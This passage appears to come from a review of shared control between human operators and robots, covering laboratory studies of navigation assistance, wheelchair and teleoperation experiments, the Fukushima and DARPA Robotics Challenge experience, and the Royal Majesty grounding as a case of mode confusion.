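The same laboratory had already tried another method. Kalliokoski, Sakcak and colleagues (2022), in *HI-DWA*, let the user influence each movement command. Their controller repeatedly simulates the commands the robot could carry out next, rejects those that would hit an obstacle, and picks the one with the lowest cost. While the user is steering, the cost is

*J* = *J*_nav + 400|*v*_h − *v*| + 800|*ω*_h − *ω*|.

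*J*_nav is low for movements that follow the planned path and approach the goal. The other two terms penalise a candidate command if its speed *v* or turning rate *ω* differs from the values the user wants, *v*_h and *ω*_h. The two path-following terms have weights of only 32, so the user's wishes count heavily.

But steering doesn't change the robot's preference for the shortest route. When the user lets go, the robot carries straight on for two seconds, and then the path terms pull it back. A user who had steered around potholes that the robot couldn't detect might see it head for the next one. The researchers later wrote that this left users "fighting against the robot".

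In the 2022 experiment, 32 people drove a simulated robot with this form of shared control and with a button for switching to manual control. They finished sooner with shared control (172 seconds versus 187), and 22 of them found it easier, but only 16 preferred it. The other 16 preferred switching. One of them said "it was always clear who was in control" when switching, and called shared control "a constant struggle". People also had no way to stop the robot under shared control.

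The 2025 method changes the map that the planner uses. The planner divides the floor into cells, gives each a cost from 0 to 255, and looks for the cheapest route. The user sees this route as a line, holds a trigger and pushes the joystick left or right to choose how far to move it. When the user releases the trigger, the software creates a strip of low cost at that distance, roughly parallel to the old route, by making the cells around it more expensive. The cost of a cell is

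*g* = max(*g*_obs, *g*_obs + *g*_ui),

where *g*_obs depends on the distance to known obstacles and *g*_ui on the user's input. The user can therefore make a cell more expensive but never cheaper, so no input can make a known obstacle look like open floor.

As an invented example, suppose the planner assigns each metre a penalty of 1 inside the strip and 4 outside it. Ten metres along the old route now have a total penalty of 40. Moving two metres sideways into the strip, following it for ten metres and moving two metres back totals 8 + 10 + 8 = 26, so the planner takes the detour. Unlike the earlier method, this one keeps the strip on the map after the user lets go.

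### Two studies without a winner

Participants wore a virtual-reality headset and inspected a forest where someone had dumped toxic waste. The robot could drive itself to a fixed goal but couldn't detect the pools of waste or the people standing on the path, so participants had to keep it away from the waste. Their commands took one second to reach the robot. Each study had 20 participants, who used both shared control and switching, in varying order.

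In the first study, a green glow on the ground marked the waste. In the second, participants heard a Geiger counter instead and also had to report any animals they saw. The researchers added the reporting task because people who only had to drive might not benefit from help with driving.

| Measure | Shared control | Switching | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload, first study | 48.5 | 50.9 | 0.21 |
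| Workload, second study | 50.6 | 50.3 | 0.18 |
| Hazard exposure, first study | 55.4 | 53.3 | 0.20 |
| Hazard exposure, second study | 72.7 | 79.3 | 0.35 |
| Completion time, first study | 283 s | 287 s | 0.19 |
| Completion time, second study | 324 s | 335 s | 0.24 |
| People who preferred it, first study | 9 | 11 | – |
| People who preferred it, second study | 10 | 10 | – |

None of the differences was significant. People felt about equally in control with both methods, and their locus of control didn't predict which they preferred.

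A change in the switching condition may explain why shared control saved time in 2022 but not in 2025. In 2022, the robot stopped when the user pressed the button and stayed still until the user steered. In 2025, it kept moving at 1 m/s unless the user slowed it down. The stops may account for some of the 15 seconds that shared control saved in 2022.

Nobody has compared the two shared methods directly, so it isn't clear whether moving the route ended the feeling of fighting the robot. Some people who preferred switching in 2025 still gave greater control as their reason. Others preferred shared control because it took less effort or was easier to use with the delay. At 1 m/s, the robot travels a metre before a steering command reaches it. This delay matters less to someone choosing a path than to someone steering around a pool.

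Only the user could start a switch in these studies, so they compare shared control with human-initiative control. To test whether shared control reduces conflict compared with mixed-initiative control, the studies would have needed a third condition in which the software could also start a switch.

### What the Bayes factors add

A non-significant result can mean that two methods are equally good or that the experiment was too small to detect a difference. Dienes (2014), in *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results*, recommends Bayes factors as one way to distinguish these cases. A Bayes factor compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses, here that the methods differ and that they don't. For workload in the first study, the factor of 0.21 means that the data are about 4.8 times as probable if there is no difference. If both hypotheses were considered equally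 likely beforehand, the probability of no difference is now about 83%. A factor close to 1 would have left it near 50%, which *Replication of null results* describes as absence of evidence, not evidence of absence.

Kalliokoski and colleagues call Bayes factors below 0.2 strong support for no difference. *Early stopping in clinical PET studies* reproduces the more usual scale, on which strong evidence requires a factor below 0.1 and anything from 0.1 to 0.33 is moderate. On that scale, most of the results are moderate evidence, and the one for hazard exposure in the second study is weak.

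The factors also depend on how large a difference the researchers expected if there was one. They used a standard Cauchy distribution, which gives a 50% chance to effects larger than one standard deviation. For workload in the first study, one standard deviation is about 16 points on a 100-point scale. The low factor is therefore better evidence against a large difference than against a small one.

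The confidence interval implied by the telepresence study's *t*-test runs from a 10-point reduction in workload with shared control to a 5-point increase. In the 2016 maze experiment, having a button lowered workload by 6.4 points compared with teleoperation, so the telepresence study could have missed a benefit of that size.

### A wheelchair that needed correcting

Shared control can hide how badly the software drives, because the user keeps correcting it. *CoNav Chair* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a powered wheelchair with 21 adults without impairments. The course was a narrow corridor about 25 metres long, with eight whiteboards on alternating sides to force a zigzag and two inflatable mannequins as pedestrians. Each participant travelled it twice in each of three modes.

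| Mode | Collisions in 42 runs | Average time | Joystick use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 27 | 92.1 s | 61% |
| Autonomous | 158 | 72.8 s | None |
| Shared | 18 | 72.5 s | 14% |

Shared control led to significantly fewer collisions than autonomous navigation, but not significantly fewer than manual driving (*p* = 0.126). In five of the shared-control runs, a collision stopped the wheelchair just short of the end, compared with two runs in each of the other modes.

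Xu and colleagues think the autonomous mode collided so often because it tried to take the shortest route, which passed close to the obstacles, and because the passenger couldn't correct it. They also suggest that software may misinterpret surroundings that change quickly, but the whiteboards didn't move. A delay in the wheelchair's hardware could have contributed, since a route with little clearance leaves no room for a late turn.

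In shared mode, the wheelchair follows a weighted average of the user's path and the software's planned path. The weight on the user's path rises with the number of joystick commands, *k*, that the user gives in a short period. The paper gives this weight as 1 − *e*^*k*, which is negative for any positive *k*, so the intended formula is presumably 1 − *e*^(−*k*). One command would then give a weight of 0.63, and three would give 0.95. With no commands, the weight is zero and the wheelchair follows the software's path.

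In autonomous mode, the software hit something about every seven metres. A passenger who trusted shared control and left the joystick alone could expect a similar collision rate. Users can therefore over-rely on shared control if they stop correcting it, even though there is no mode switch to forget.

These participants had good reason to keep correcting the wheelchair. They all used the modes in the same order, with shared control last, and had just experienced an average of 7.5 collisions in autonomous mode. They also knew the corridor by then, which could account for shared control's small improvement over manual driving. Someone whose wheelchair had driven well for a month would probably watch it less closely, and some people who need such a wheelchair can't make quick corrections.

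Some participants said the wheelchair responded late, so they pushed the joystick again and the wheelchair turned too far. The weighting could make this worse, because every extra push increases the user's share of control.

### Help that depends on confidence

*CoNav Chair* sets the user's share by how often they use the joystick. *Robot Trajectron V2* sets it by how confident the software is about what the user wants. In one dimension, its estimate of the movement the user intends is

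*μ* + *K*(*u* − *μ*), with *K* = *σ*²/(*σ*² + *n*²),

where *u* is the user's command, *μ* is the software's prediction, *σ*² is the variance of that prediction and *n*² is the noise in the controls. Suppose that the user commands a left turn of 10 degrees per second and the software predicts 30. If the prediction's variance is nine times the noise, *K* is 0.9 and the robot turns at 12. If it is a ninth of the noise, *K* is 0.1 and the robot turns at 28. In Dragan and Srinivasa's formalism, *a* is 1 − *K*. The paper states at one point that greater uncertainty means stronger assistance, but the formula and its own examples of overridden commands show the opposite.

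The software also keeps a separate prediction for each manoeuvre, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, and chooses between them instead of averaging. This is meant to avoid the collisions that averaging two safe commands can cause. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) notes that these collisions can be very hard to predict.

In simulation, 26 novices used a keyboard to steer a robot to a target, with 20 attempts per method. When they drove directly, they collided in 5.4% of attempts. With *Robot Trajectron V2*, they never collided, but they failed to reach the target within 100 commands in 2.7% of attempts (about 14 of 520). In the failures the paper illustrates, the software either stopped the user from taking another way around an obstacle or predicted the wrong target with high confidence and held the robot near it. The researchers had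 trained the software on routes from a path planner, not from people, so it had not learned some of the ways people go around obstacles.

An operator at a hazard sign could get stuck in the same way, with no button to take back full control.

The participants also tried an older blended method, which inferred the target and pushed the robot away from obstacles. They felt less in control with it than with direct driving, and less safe, although its collision rate of 5.8% was almost the same. They sometimes paused to work out what it was doing. Mode confusion includes being unsure what the software will do, which can happen without a handover. With *Robot Trajectron V2*, people felt more in control than with the older method, and 19 of the 26 liked it best.

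### Guessing where the operator is going

*A Shared Control Framework for Mobile Robots with Planning-Level Intention Prediction* describes software that uses the operator's steering to predict a new route. When the operator drives the robot off its path, the software draws a cone in the direction of recent travel, picks a point at the far end and replans the path to the final goal through that point. The operator can stop steering once the path on the screen looks right.

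The software also has to infer whether the operator wants a new route or is only making a small correction. In simulation, the learned version rarely replanned at junctions, where the operator could be heading in several directions, and replanned more often along passages, where there were fewer possibilities. A simpler version replanned at every opportunity while the operator was steering. On a map with narrow passages, it replanned 30 times per run, compared with about six for the learned version, and sometimes replaced a path that already suited the operator. The operator then had to steer for 29 seconds instead of 20. These replacements conflicted with the operator's plan even though the software never took over the joystick.

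Ten people then searched a small indoor area with a real robot. They steered for 52 seconds with the learned version, 57 with the simpler one and 130 when they drove directly with help avoiding obstacles. Direct driving always came first, so practice may explain part of the difference, but most of it is probably due to the software's ability to drive between corrections. Ratings of feeling in control did not differ significantly between the two shared versions (*p* = 0.064). Participants didn't give this rating after direct driving, so the experiment can't show whether sharing control made them feel less in charge.

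According to the paper, the prediction works less well when operators suddenly change their minds, back up, or look into an area before deciding whether to enter it. Search operators do all of these, so the method could replan needlessly while an operator is exploring.

### Not knowing whose movement it is

Under blended control, the operator has no modes to confuse, but may not know how much of the robot's movement comes from their own commands. If the operator commands a turn of 10 degrees per second and the robot turns at 20, the software may have added the difference, or the joystick may be sensitive. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* describes a similar problem when people act together, where it becomes unclear who is in control because they can't observe each other's intentions or motor commands.

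Asking people how much control they had doesn't reliably show how much they actually had. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* describes an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which people used two keys to move a dot into a square. In one condition, the computer secretly prevented the dot from moving away from the square. With this help, people did better and felt more in control, even though more of their key presses had no effect.

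Help that people notice can reduce their sense of agency, the feeling that they are acting themselves. In *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses*, users felt less agency when a robotic device tightened their grip on a slipping object. The reduction was smaller when the device acted at about the moment the user would have reacted. With this timing, a few people did not notice the help and still reported high agency, perhaps because they took the device's movements for their own.

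Unnoticed help could also distort the comparison between trust and self-confidence that Lee and Moray described. An operator who gets through a doorway because the software corrected the steering may credit their own skill. Their self-confidence would rise while their trust in the software stayed the same, and they might later choose to drive by hand where they needed help.

Some blended controllers also take full control briefly without telling the operator. When monkeys steered a simulated robot through brain implants, *Robot Trajectron V2* took full control for three steps, or 0.15 seconds, whenever a command would have caused a collision. An alarm for each takeover would be useless, but an operator who never learns about them can't tell whether a run went well because of good steering or because the software repeatedly prevented collisions.

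An experimenter could measure this uncertainty by secretly varying the software's share of control between runs and asking participants to estimate it. Unlike ratings of felt control, these estimates could be checked against the controller's log. None of the navigation studies described here did this.

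## Evidence from field exercises, deployed systems and accident reports

Outside the laboratory, operators may work for hours with a system that has worked well for years, and nobody warns them before it fails. Few field records concern robots that switch between human and software control, because people still drive most robots in dangerous places by hand. There is a much fuller record from a cruise ship, where people lost track of what its automatic navigation was doing.

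### A nuclear exercise without autonomy

*Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (Chiou, Epsimos et al., 2022) describes a five-day exercise in Karlsruhe in which robotics researchers trained as operators. The invitation came from Kerntechnische Hilfdienst GmbH (KHG), which the German nuclear industry founded in 1977 to respond to accidents. KHG's robots have no autonomous functions, so the trainees controlled everything manually from a distance.

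In the second of two missions, a trainee drove a robot with an arm and four cameras to a mock-up of a contaminated room. To open the door, the trainee had to hook a wire loop over the handle and then reverse the robot while moving its arm. Inside, the trainee had to find an object the size of an AA battery on the floor, put it in a shielded container and drive out again. The mission took about 65 minutes on average. Two of the three trainees needed a team member near the robot to guide them as they backed it out, which would not be possible in a real accident.

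Chiou and colleagues conclude that demands on the operator's attention degraded performance the most. The cameras had a narrow view, and the lighting and picture quality varied. The trainees had to make sense of this video while controlling a complicated arm, and as they tired they made many unnecessary movements. A run through the Birmingham maze lasted about five to eight minutes, too short for much of this fatigue to appear.

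The researchers recommend letting operators hand some of the work to software. The exercise is better evidence for their diagnosis than for this remedy, because nobody tried the mission with software help. The trainees assessed the exercise themselves, and some of them had designed control switchers. Much of the difficulty came from using the arm, whereas EMICS only switches driving between the operator and the software. Autonomous driving might have let the trainees rest on the way to the door, but they would still have had to open it themselves.

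Operators can make mode errors even with a robot that has no autonomy. On this robot, a touchscreen switched the controls between wheels, flippers, both together, cameras and arm. An operator who forgot the setting could move a flipper when they meant to drive. The paper reports no such mistakes, though the trainees found the control unit cumbersome.

A second, smaller robot with its own operator followed the main one to show it from outside. *Tethered Aerial Visual Assistance* (2020) notes that operators at Fukushima also used robots in pairs. Two sets of operators find it hard to coordinate the view, while one person running both robots becomes frustrated. The paper's solution is to automate only the camera robot, a tethered drone. The operator keeps control of the main robot throughout, which avoids conflict with the software over who controls it.

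### Why people drove the Fukushima robots by hand

Chiou and colleagues attributed the use of pure teleoperation at Fukushima to a lack of trust, since some of the robots had autonomous functions. The 2022 paper makes the same argument about disaster robots in general, and cites a 2013 account of the Fukushima response by Nagatani and colleagues. But operators who distrusted the software would have chosen teleoperation whether or not their doubts were justified.

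Many of the known problems at Fukushima Daiichi had little to do with who was driving. TEPCO (2016), the plant's owner, reports that in two months, before a tracked robot called Quince was used there, engineers replaced its radio link with a cable, added cameras and sensors, and made it more reliable, easier to operate and better on stairs. Asama (2024) names communication failures, operating mistakes and radiation damage as direct factors, and recommends training and better interfaces to reduce operating mistakes. *Emergency response by robots to Fukushima‐Daiichi accident* includes organisation and the way the work was run among the main lessons.

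On one mission, Quince went down a flight of stairs and stopped on a landing too narrow for it to turn, a problem that switching drivers would not have solved. According to Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' *Robots to the Rescue*, the team gave up after 95 minutes.

The autonomy available was also limited. One version of Quince could adjust its flippers to the ground while a person drove, so that people without special training could drive it up steps. Operators, particularly novices, might have been wrong to turn down that kind of help. It is unclear how inexperienced the operators were. Chiou and colleagues write that plant workers had only brief training, while IEEE Spectrum's *Fukushima Robot Operator Writes Tell-All Blog* reports that one operator's posts described extensive training exercises. Both accounts could be true if they refer to different people or different months.

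An example with invented numbers shows how sensible operators could refuse good software. Suppose a person loses the robot on 10% of missions. The software loses it on 5% in a test building, but would lose it on 30% if the damage in the reactor building confused it. If *p* is the chance that the test results carry over, the software is the better driver only when

5*p* + 30(1 − *p*) < 10,

which means that *p* must be above 0.8. An operator who thought the chances were even should have driven by hand, even if the software would in fact have done well. Losing a robot can also have costs beyond the robot itself, because a broken one may block the way for the next.

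Some evidence suggests that operators distrust the software more than they should. Chiou and colleagues write that rescue workers who take part in research projects are more likely to use functions such as semi-autonomous control in real disasters, and cite deployments after earthquakes in Italy. This fits the theory that people who never see the software drive have no reason to start trusting it. But those workers could also have learned from experience when the software was good enough to use.

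Good judgement therefore explains the choice at Fukushima at least as well as misplaced distrust does. Showing that distrust was the cause would require evidence that the operators still refused the software after it had driven better than they did in a realistic mock-up of the damaged building.

### Operator errors at the DARPA Robotics Challenge

Later experience suggests operators were right to doubt that test results would carry over. DARPA, a US defence research agency, created its Robotics Challenge partly in response to Fukushima. At the finals in June 2015, remote operators and their robots had an hour for tasks that included driving a car, climbing out of it, turning a valve and cutting a hole in a wall. *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* (Atkeson, Babu and colleagues) collected the teams' own explanations of what went wrong. Several teams had practised on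 replicas of the course, yet small differences caused trouble. One team had problems because the drill bit was slightly longer than the one it had practised with.

Every robot at the finals was partly teleoperated and partly autonomous. Typically, an operator marked an object in the camera or laser image, and software planned the robot's movements and kept it balanced. Operators wanted to switch quickly between levels of automation, from moving a single joint to choosing a whole task. The second-place team used a sliding scale of autonomy, according to The Robot Report, and its operator could take over when the robot seemed stuck.

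Each of the top six teams had at least one major operator error that led to a fall, a long delay or a failed task. Atkeson and colleagues concluded that operators were the source of the robots' good performance and of many of their failures, although the researchers had entered the contest expecting the robots to be the problem.

Six teams out of six sounds like a high error rate, but operators can be right nearly all the time and still produce this result. Suppose that each team's operators gave 120 important commands over two one-hour runs and got 2% of them wrong. The chance of at least one error per team is

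1 − 0.98^120 ≈ 0.91,

and the chance that all six teams have one is about 57%. An estimate of the real error rate would need a count of the commands that went well. The reports were also voluntary, and Atkeson's own team was one of the competitors.

An accident with the MIT team's robot is a clear case of a forgotten mode. The robot had finished driving and was about to get out of the car, but the program that controlled its foot on the throttle was still running. It fell face first onto the asphalt and broke its right arm. The team calls this a human programming error. In Retro Report's *Teaching Robots to Do Easy Stuff Is Still Hard*, a student calls it "just a user error" and explains that the robot had about a hundred processes running. Each process that someone must remember to stop adds another chance for this kind of error. The software hadn't changed the mode by itself, so removing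 its authority to switch modes would not have prevented the fall.

Another incident supports giving software some authority. Atkeson and colleagues understand that one robot crashed its car when it lost contact with its operators, although it could easily have stopped by itself or driven the whole course. The designers of EMICS built it partly to deal with loss of contact, but they never tested it in that situation. The crash shows that the problem occurs, though a rule that stops the vehicle when the signal fails might have been enough to prevent the crash.

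A team from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon University used a rule of this kind for balance. *No Falls, No Resets*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, describes the team's software, which detects an approaching failure, stops the current movement and lets a remote operator step in. When the robot began to push itself over during the drill task, the software froze it, and an operator manually moved it back to a stable position. The team credits the detector with preventing several falls during practice and at the contest.

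Stopping the robot before handing over control gives the operator time to work out what has happened, whereas in an ordinary switch the operator may take over a robot that is already in trouble. This works only if standing still is safe. A ground robot can usually wait in a doorway, but a car on a busy road or a ship in a current may be unable to wait safely.

The teams differed in their robots, software and practice, so the failures don't show which arrangement of control is best. Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017) recorded attempts, times and critical incidents in *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* and compared them with how each team controlled its robot. Teams tended to do better when they balanced the operator's abilities with the robot's. This is a correlation across teams, and a well-prepared team may have had both a better interface and a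 better robot.

### How the Royal Majesty lost its position

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket Island with 1,509 people on board. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) that the ship was about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was.

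The ship had left Bermuda for Boston the previous day, steered by an autopilot that followed a programmed route using positions from a GPS receiver. Less than an hour after departure, at about 12:52 pm, the cable to the receiver's antenna came loose. The signal returned briefly and then failed for the rest of the voyage.

When the receiver lost the satellites, it switched to dead reckoning. It started from the last known position and estimated each new one from the ship's speed and heading, without correcting for drift caused by wind and current. The autopilot continued to follow these estimates. Over the next 33.5 hours, the ship drifted 17 miles off its route, or about half a mile an hour.

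The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot didn't check for that mark because its designers expected a receiver without satellite signals to send blank positions or stop sending positions. The receiver's engineers, who worked for another manufacturer, expected any connected device to check the mark. Both devices worked as designed, but the combination failed without any warning at the main console.

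The autopilot did have an alarm for bad positions. It calculated its own dead-reckoned position, *a*, and compared it with the position from the GPS receiver, *g*. The alarm sounded if

|*g* − *a*| > 200 metres.

This worked while *g* came from satellites. Once the receiver changed mode, it calculated *g* from the same compass and speed readings that the autopilot used for *a*. Both positions then drifted together away from the ship's true position, so the difference between them stayed close to zero however large the error became.

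Investigators could time the mode change almost to the second because a separate recorder logged the ship's course and speed from the GPS receiver. From 1:11 pm, the recorded course alternated between 197 and 0 degrees, while the ship was steering about 336. This record is much better evidence than the officers' memories. The chief officer testified that he compared the GPS with Loran-C, an older radio navigation system, at 5 pm and 6 pm on the second day and found their positions about a mile apart. If the drift was roughly steady, they should have been 14 or 15 miles apart by then.

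### Eight missed cues

The officers had many chances to discover the error, some of which lasted for the whole voyage.

| Cue | When | Why it didn't help |
|---|---|---|
| A one-second series of chirps from the receiver | When the signal failed | The receiver was in the chart room behind the main console, with no louder alarm connected |
| "DR" and "SOL" on the receiver's screen, for dead reckoning and no satellite position | For the rest of the voyage | Officers read the coordinates but not the small letters |
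| The position on Loran-C | Throughout | Officers treated it as a backup and made no effective comparison |
| The buoy at the start of the shipping lane | About 6:45 pm | A different buoy appeared on radar where they expected this one, and glare hid it from view |
| A yellow light, then high red lights | From about 8:30 pm | The second officer acknowledged the lookouts' reports but took no action |
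| The absence of the next buoy | Before 9:45 pm | The second officer told the captain that he had seen it |
| The depth alarm | Up to 40 minutes before grounding | The crew had left it at its harbour setting of zero |
| Blue and white water ahead | Shortly after 10:10 pm | The second officer again took no action |

The officers knew what "DR" and "SOL" meant and had seen them on earlier voyages, when the GPS signal sometimes failed for a few minutes. During those failures, the autopilot's alarm usually sounded and the map on the radar screen jumped about, so the officers had learned to expect GPS faults to be obvious. On this voyage the map moved smoothly and the alarm stayed silent, so their experience gave them no reason to suspect a fault.

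The letters on the receiver were the primary sign of trouble and the alarm was meant as a backup, but the officers relied on the alarm alone. The NTSB calls this an inversion of primary and backup indicators, a term from Wiener and Curry.

The officers also had less independent information than they seemed to have. The captain required them to plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, and when he visited the bridge he compared the chart with the radar map. The two agreed because the officers had copied the positions from the same GPS receiver that supplied the map. Bainbridge had warned that people can keep a log without noticing what the numbers mean, but these officers used the numbers carefully, and the chart still gave them no information that wasn't already on the map.

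This was mode confusion, because the officers believed that the receiver was using satellites when it was only estimating the position. The mistake made their later over-reliance look like good practice. The second officer later explained that when he failed to find the next buoy, he had "checked the GPS and was on track". He thought the radar might have missed it.

Even someone with great faith in the GPS should have checked again after the red lights, since looking at the Loran-C would have taken only a few moments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the officer put the chance of a large GPS error at 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that on the right route he would miss the buoy 5% of the time and see such lights 1% of the time, but that both were almost certain if the ship was far off course. Together, the two observations make a large error about 2,000 times as likely relative to no error,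 raising its probability to about 17%.

Moray's defence of infrequent monitoring doesn't excuse the crew either. Checking every reading would have been wasteful, but the crew would have found an error of nearly 12 miles if they had made a single proper comparison at noon on the second day.

At about 10:20 pm, the ship swerved unexpectedly and the second officer switched to manual steering. This helped little because he didn't know where he was. The captain ran to the bridge, set a second radar to a longer range and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. He ordered a hard turn to the right, but the ship ran aground before the helmsman could respond.

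### Whether another design would have prevented it

The NTSB names several probable causes: the officers' over-reliance on automation, poor training, faults in the system's design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act. It doesn't estimate how much each contributed. The second officer had learned the system during three weeks on board, without formal classes or a simulator, and none of the officers had served on a ship with this kind of integrated bridge before. The autopilot's manual had warned that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked perfectly.

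According to the NTSB, an alarm that compared GPS with Loran-C might have prevented the accident. The two systems normally differed by up to a mile near Bermuda, so a 200-metre threshold would have set the alarm off constantly. If the drift was steady, an alarm with a two-mile threshold should have sounded within about six hours of the fault, leaving more than a day to correct the course.

It is harder to say whether the officers would have responded well. During earlier GPS faults, they had learned to switch the autopilot to another mode, acknowledge the alarm and wait for the signal to return, and they might have begun the same way. If the alarm had continued for hours, someone would probably have inspected the receiver. The investigation could not test this, but researchers could do so in a simulator by giving crews the same fault with different alarms.

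### Accidents without a count of safe voyages

The grounding shows that a silent mode change can mislead a whole crew for more than a day, but not how often this happens. The manufacturer had sold 14 of these autopilot systems to owners of passenger ships. To calculate a rate, investigators would also need the hours those ships spent at sea and the number of similar faults that crews caught in time. Faults that crews catch rarely lead to a public report.

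Accident reports, however many are collected, can't show whether a factor is linked to accidents without comparable data on uneventful voyages. The NTSB quotes a paper by Rothblum and colleagues (1995), which cites a study of 100 marine accidents in which poor knowledge of equipment contributed to 35. If officers on 10% of uneventful voyages had equally poor knowledge, the odds of finding it would be 35 to 65 among the accidents and 10 to 90 among the uneventful voyages, an odds ratio of about 4.8. If the share on uneventful voyages were also 35%, the ratio would be 1, and poor knowledge would not be linked to accidents. Investigators may also find poor knowledge more readily when they are looking for the cause of an accident.

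Laboratory experiments can count both successes and failures, but they make failure unusually common. In the slalom experiments, the robot failed in most runs, and participants knew that it might. The officers of the Royal Majesty, by contrast, had used a GPS that had been highly reliable for more than three years. Laboratory results may therefore underestimate how long experienced people take to notice a rare fault. But they may also overestimate it, because a participant in a short trial has less training than a ship's officer and no shipmates to help.

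The grounding isn't entirely independent support for the laboratory findings on complacency, because the NTSB cited the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh to explain why the officers failed to monitor the GPS. The records show what the officers missed, but the explanation of why they missed it relies partly on those earlier findings.

Taking over from automation when in doubt is not always safe, as another accident shows. In 2006, the second officer of the cruise ship Crown Princess thought the ship was turning too fast under automatic steering and took the wheel, according to the NTSB's *Heeling Accident on M/V Crown Princess* (2008). The ship heeled as much as 24 degrees, injuring 298 people.
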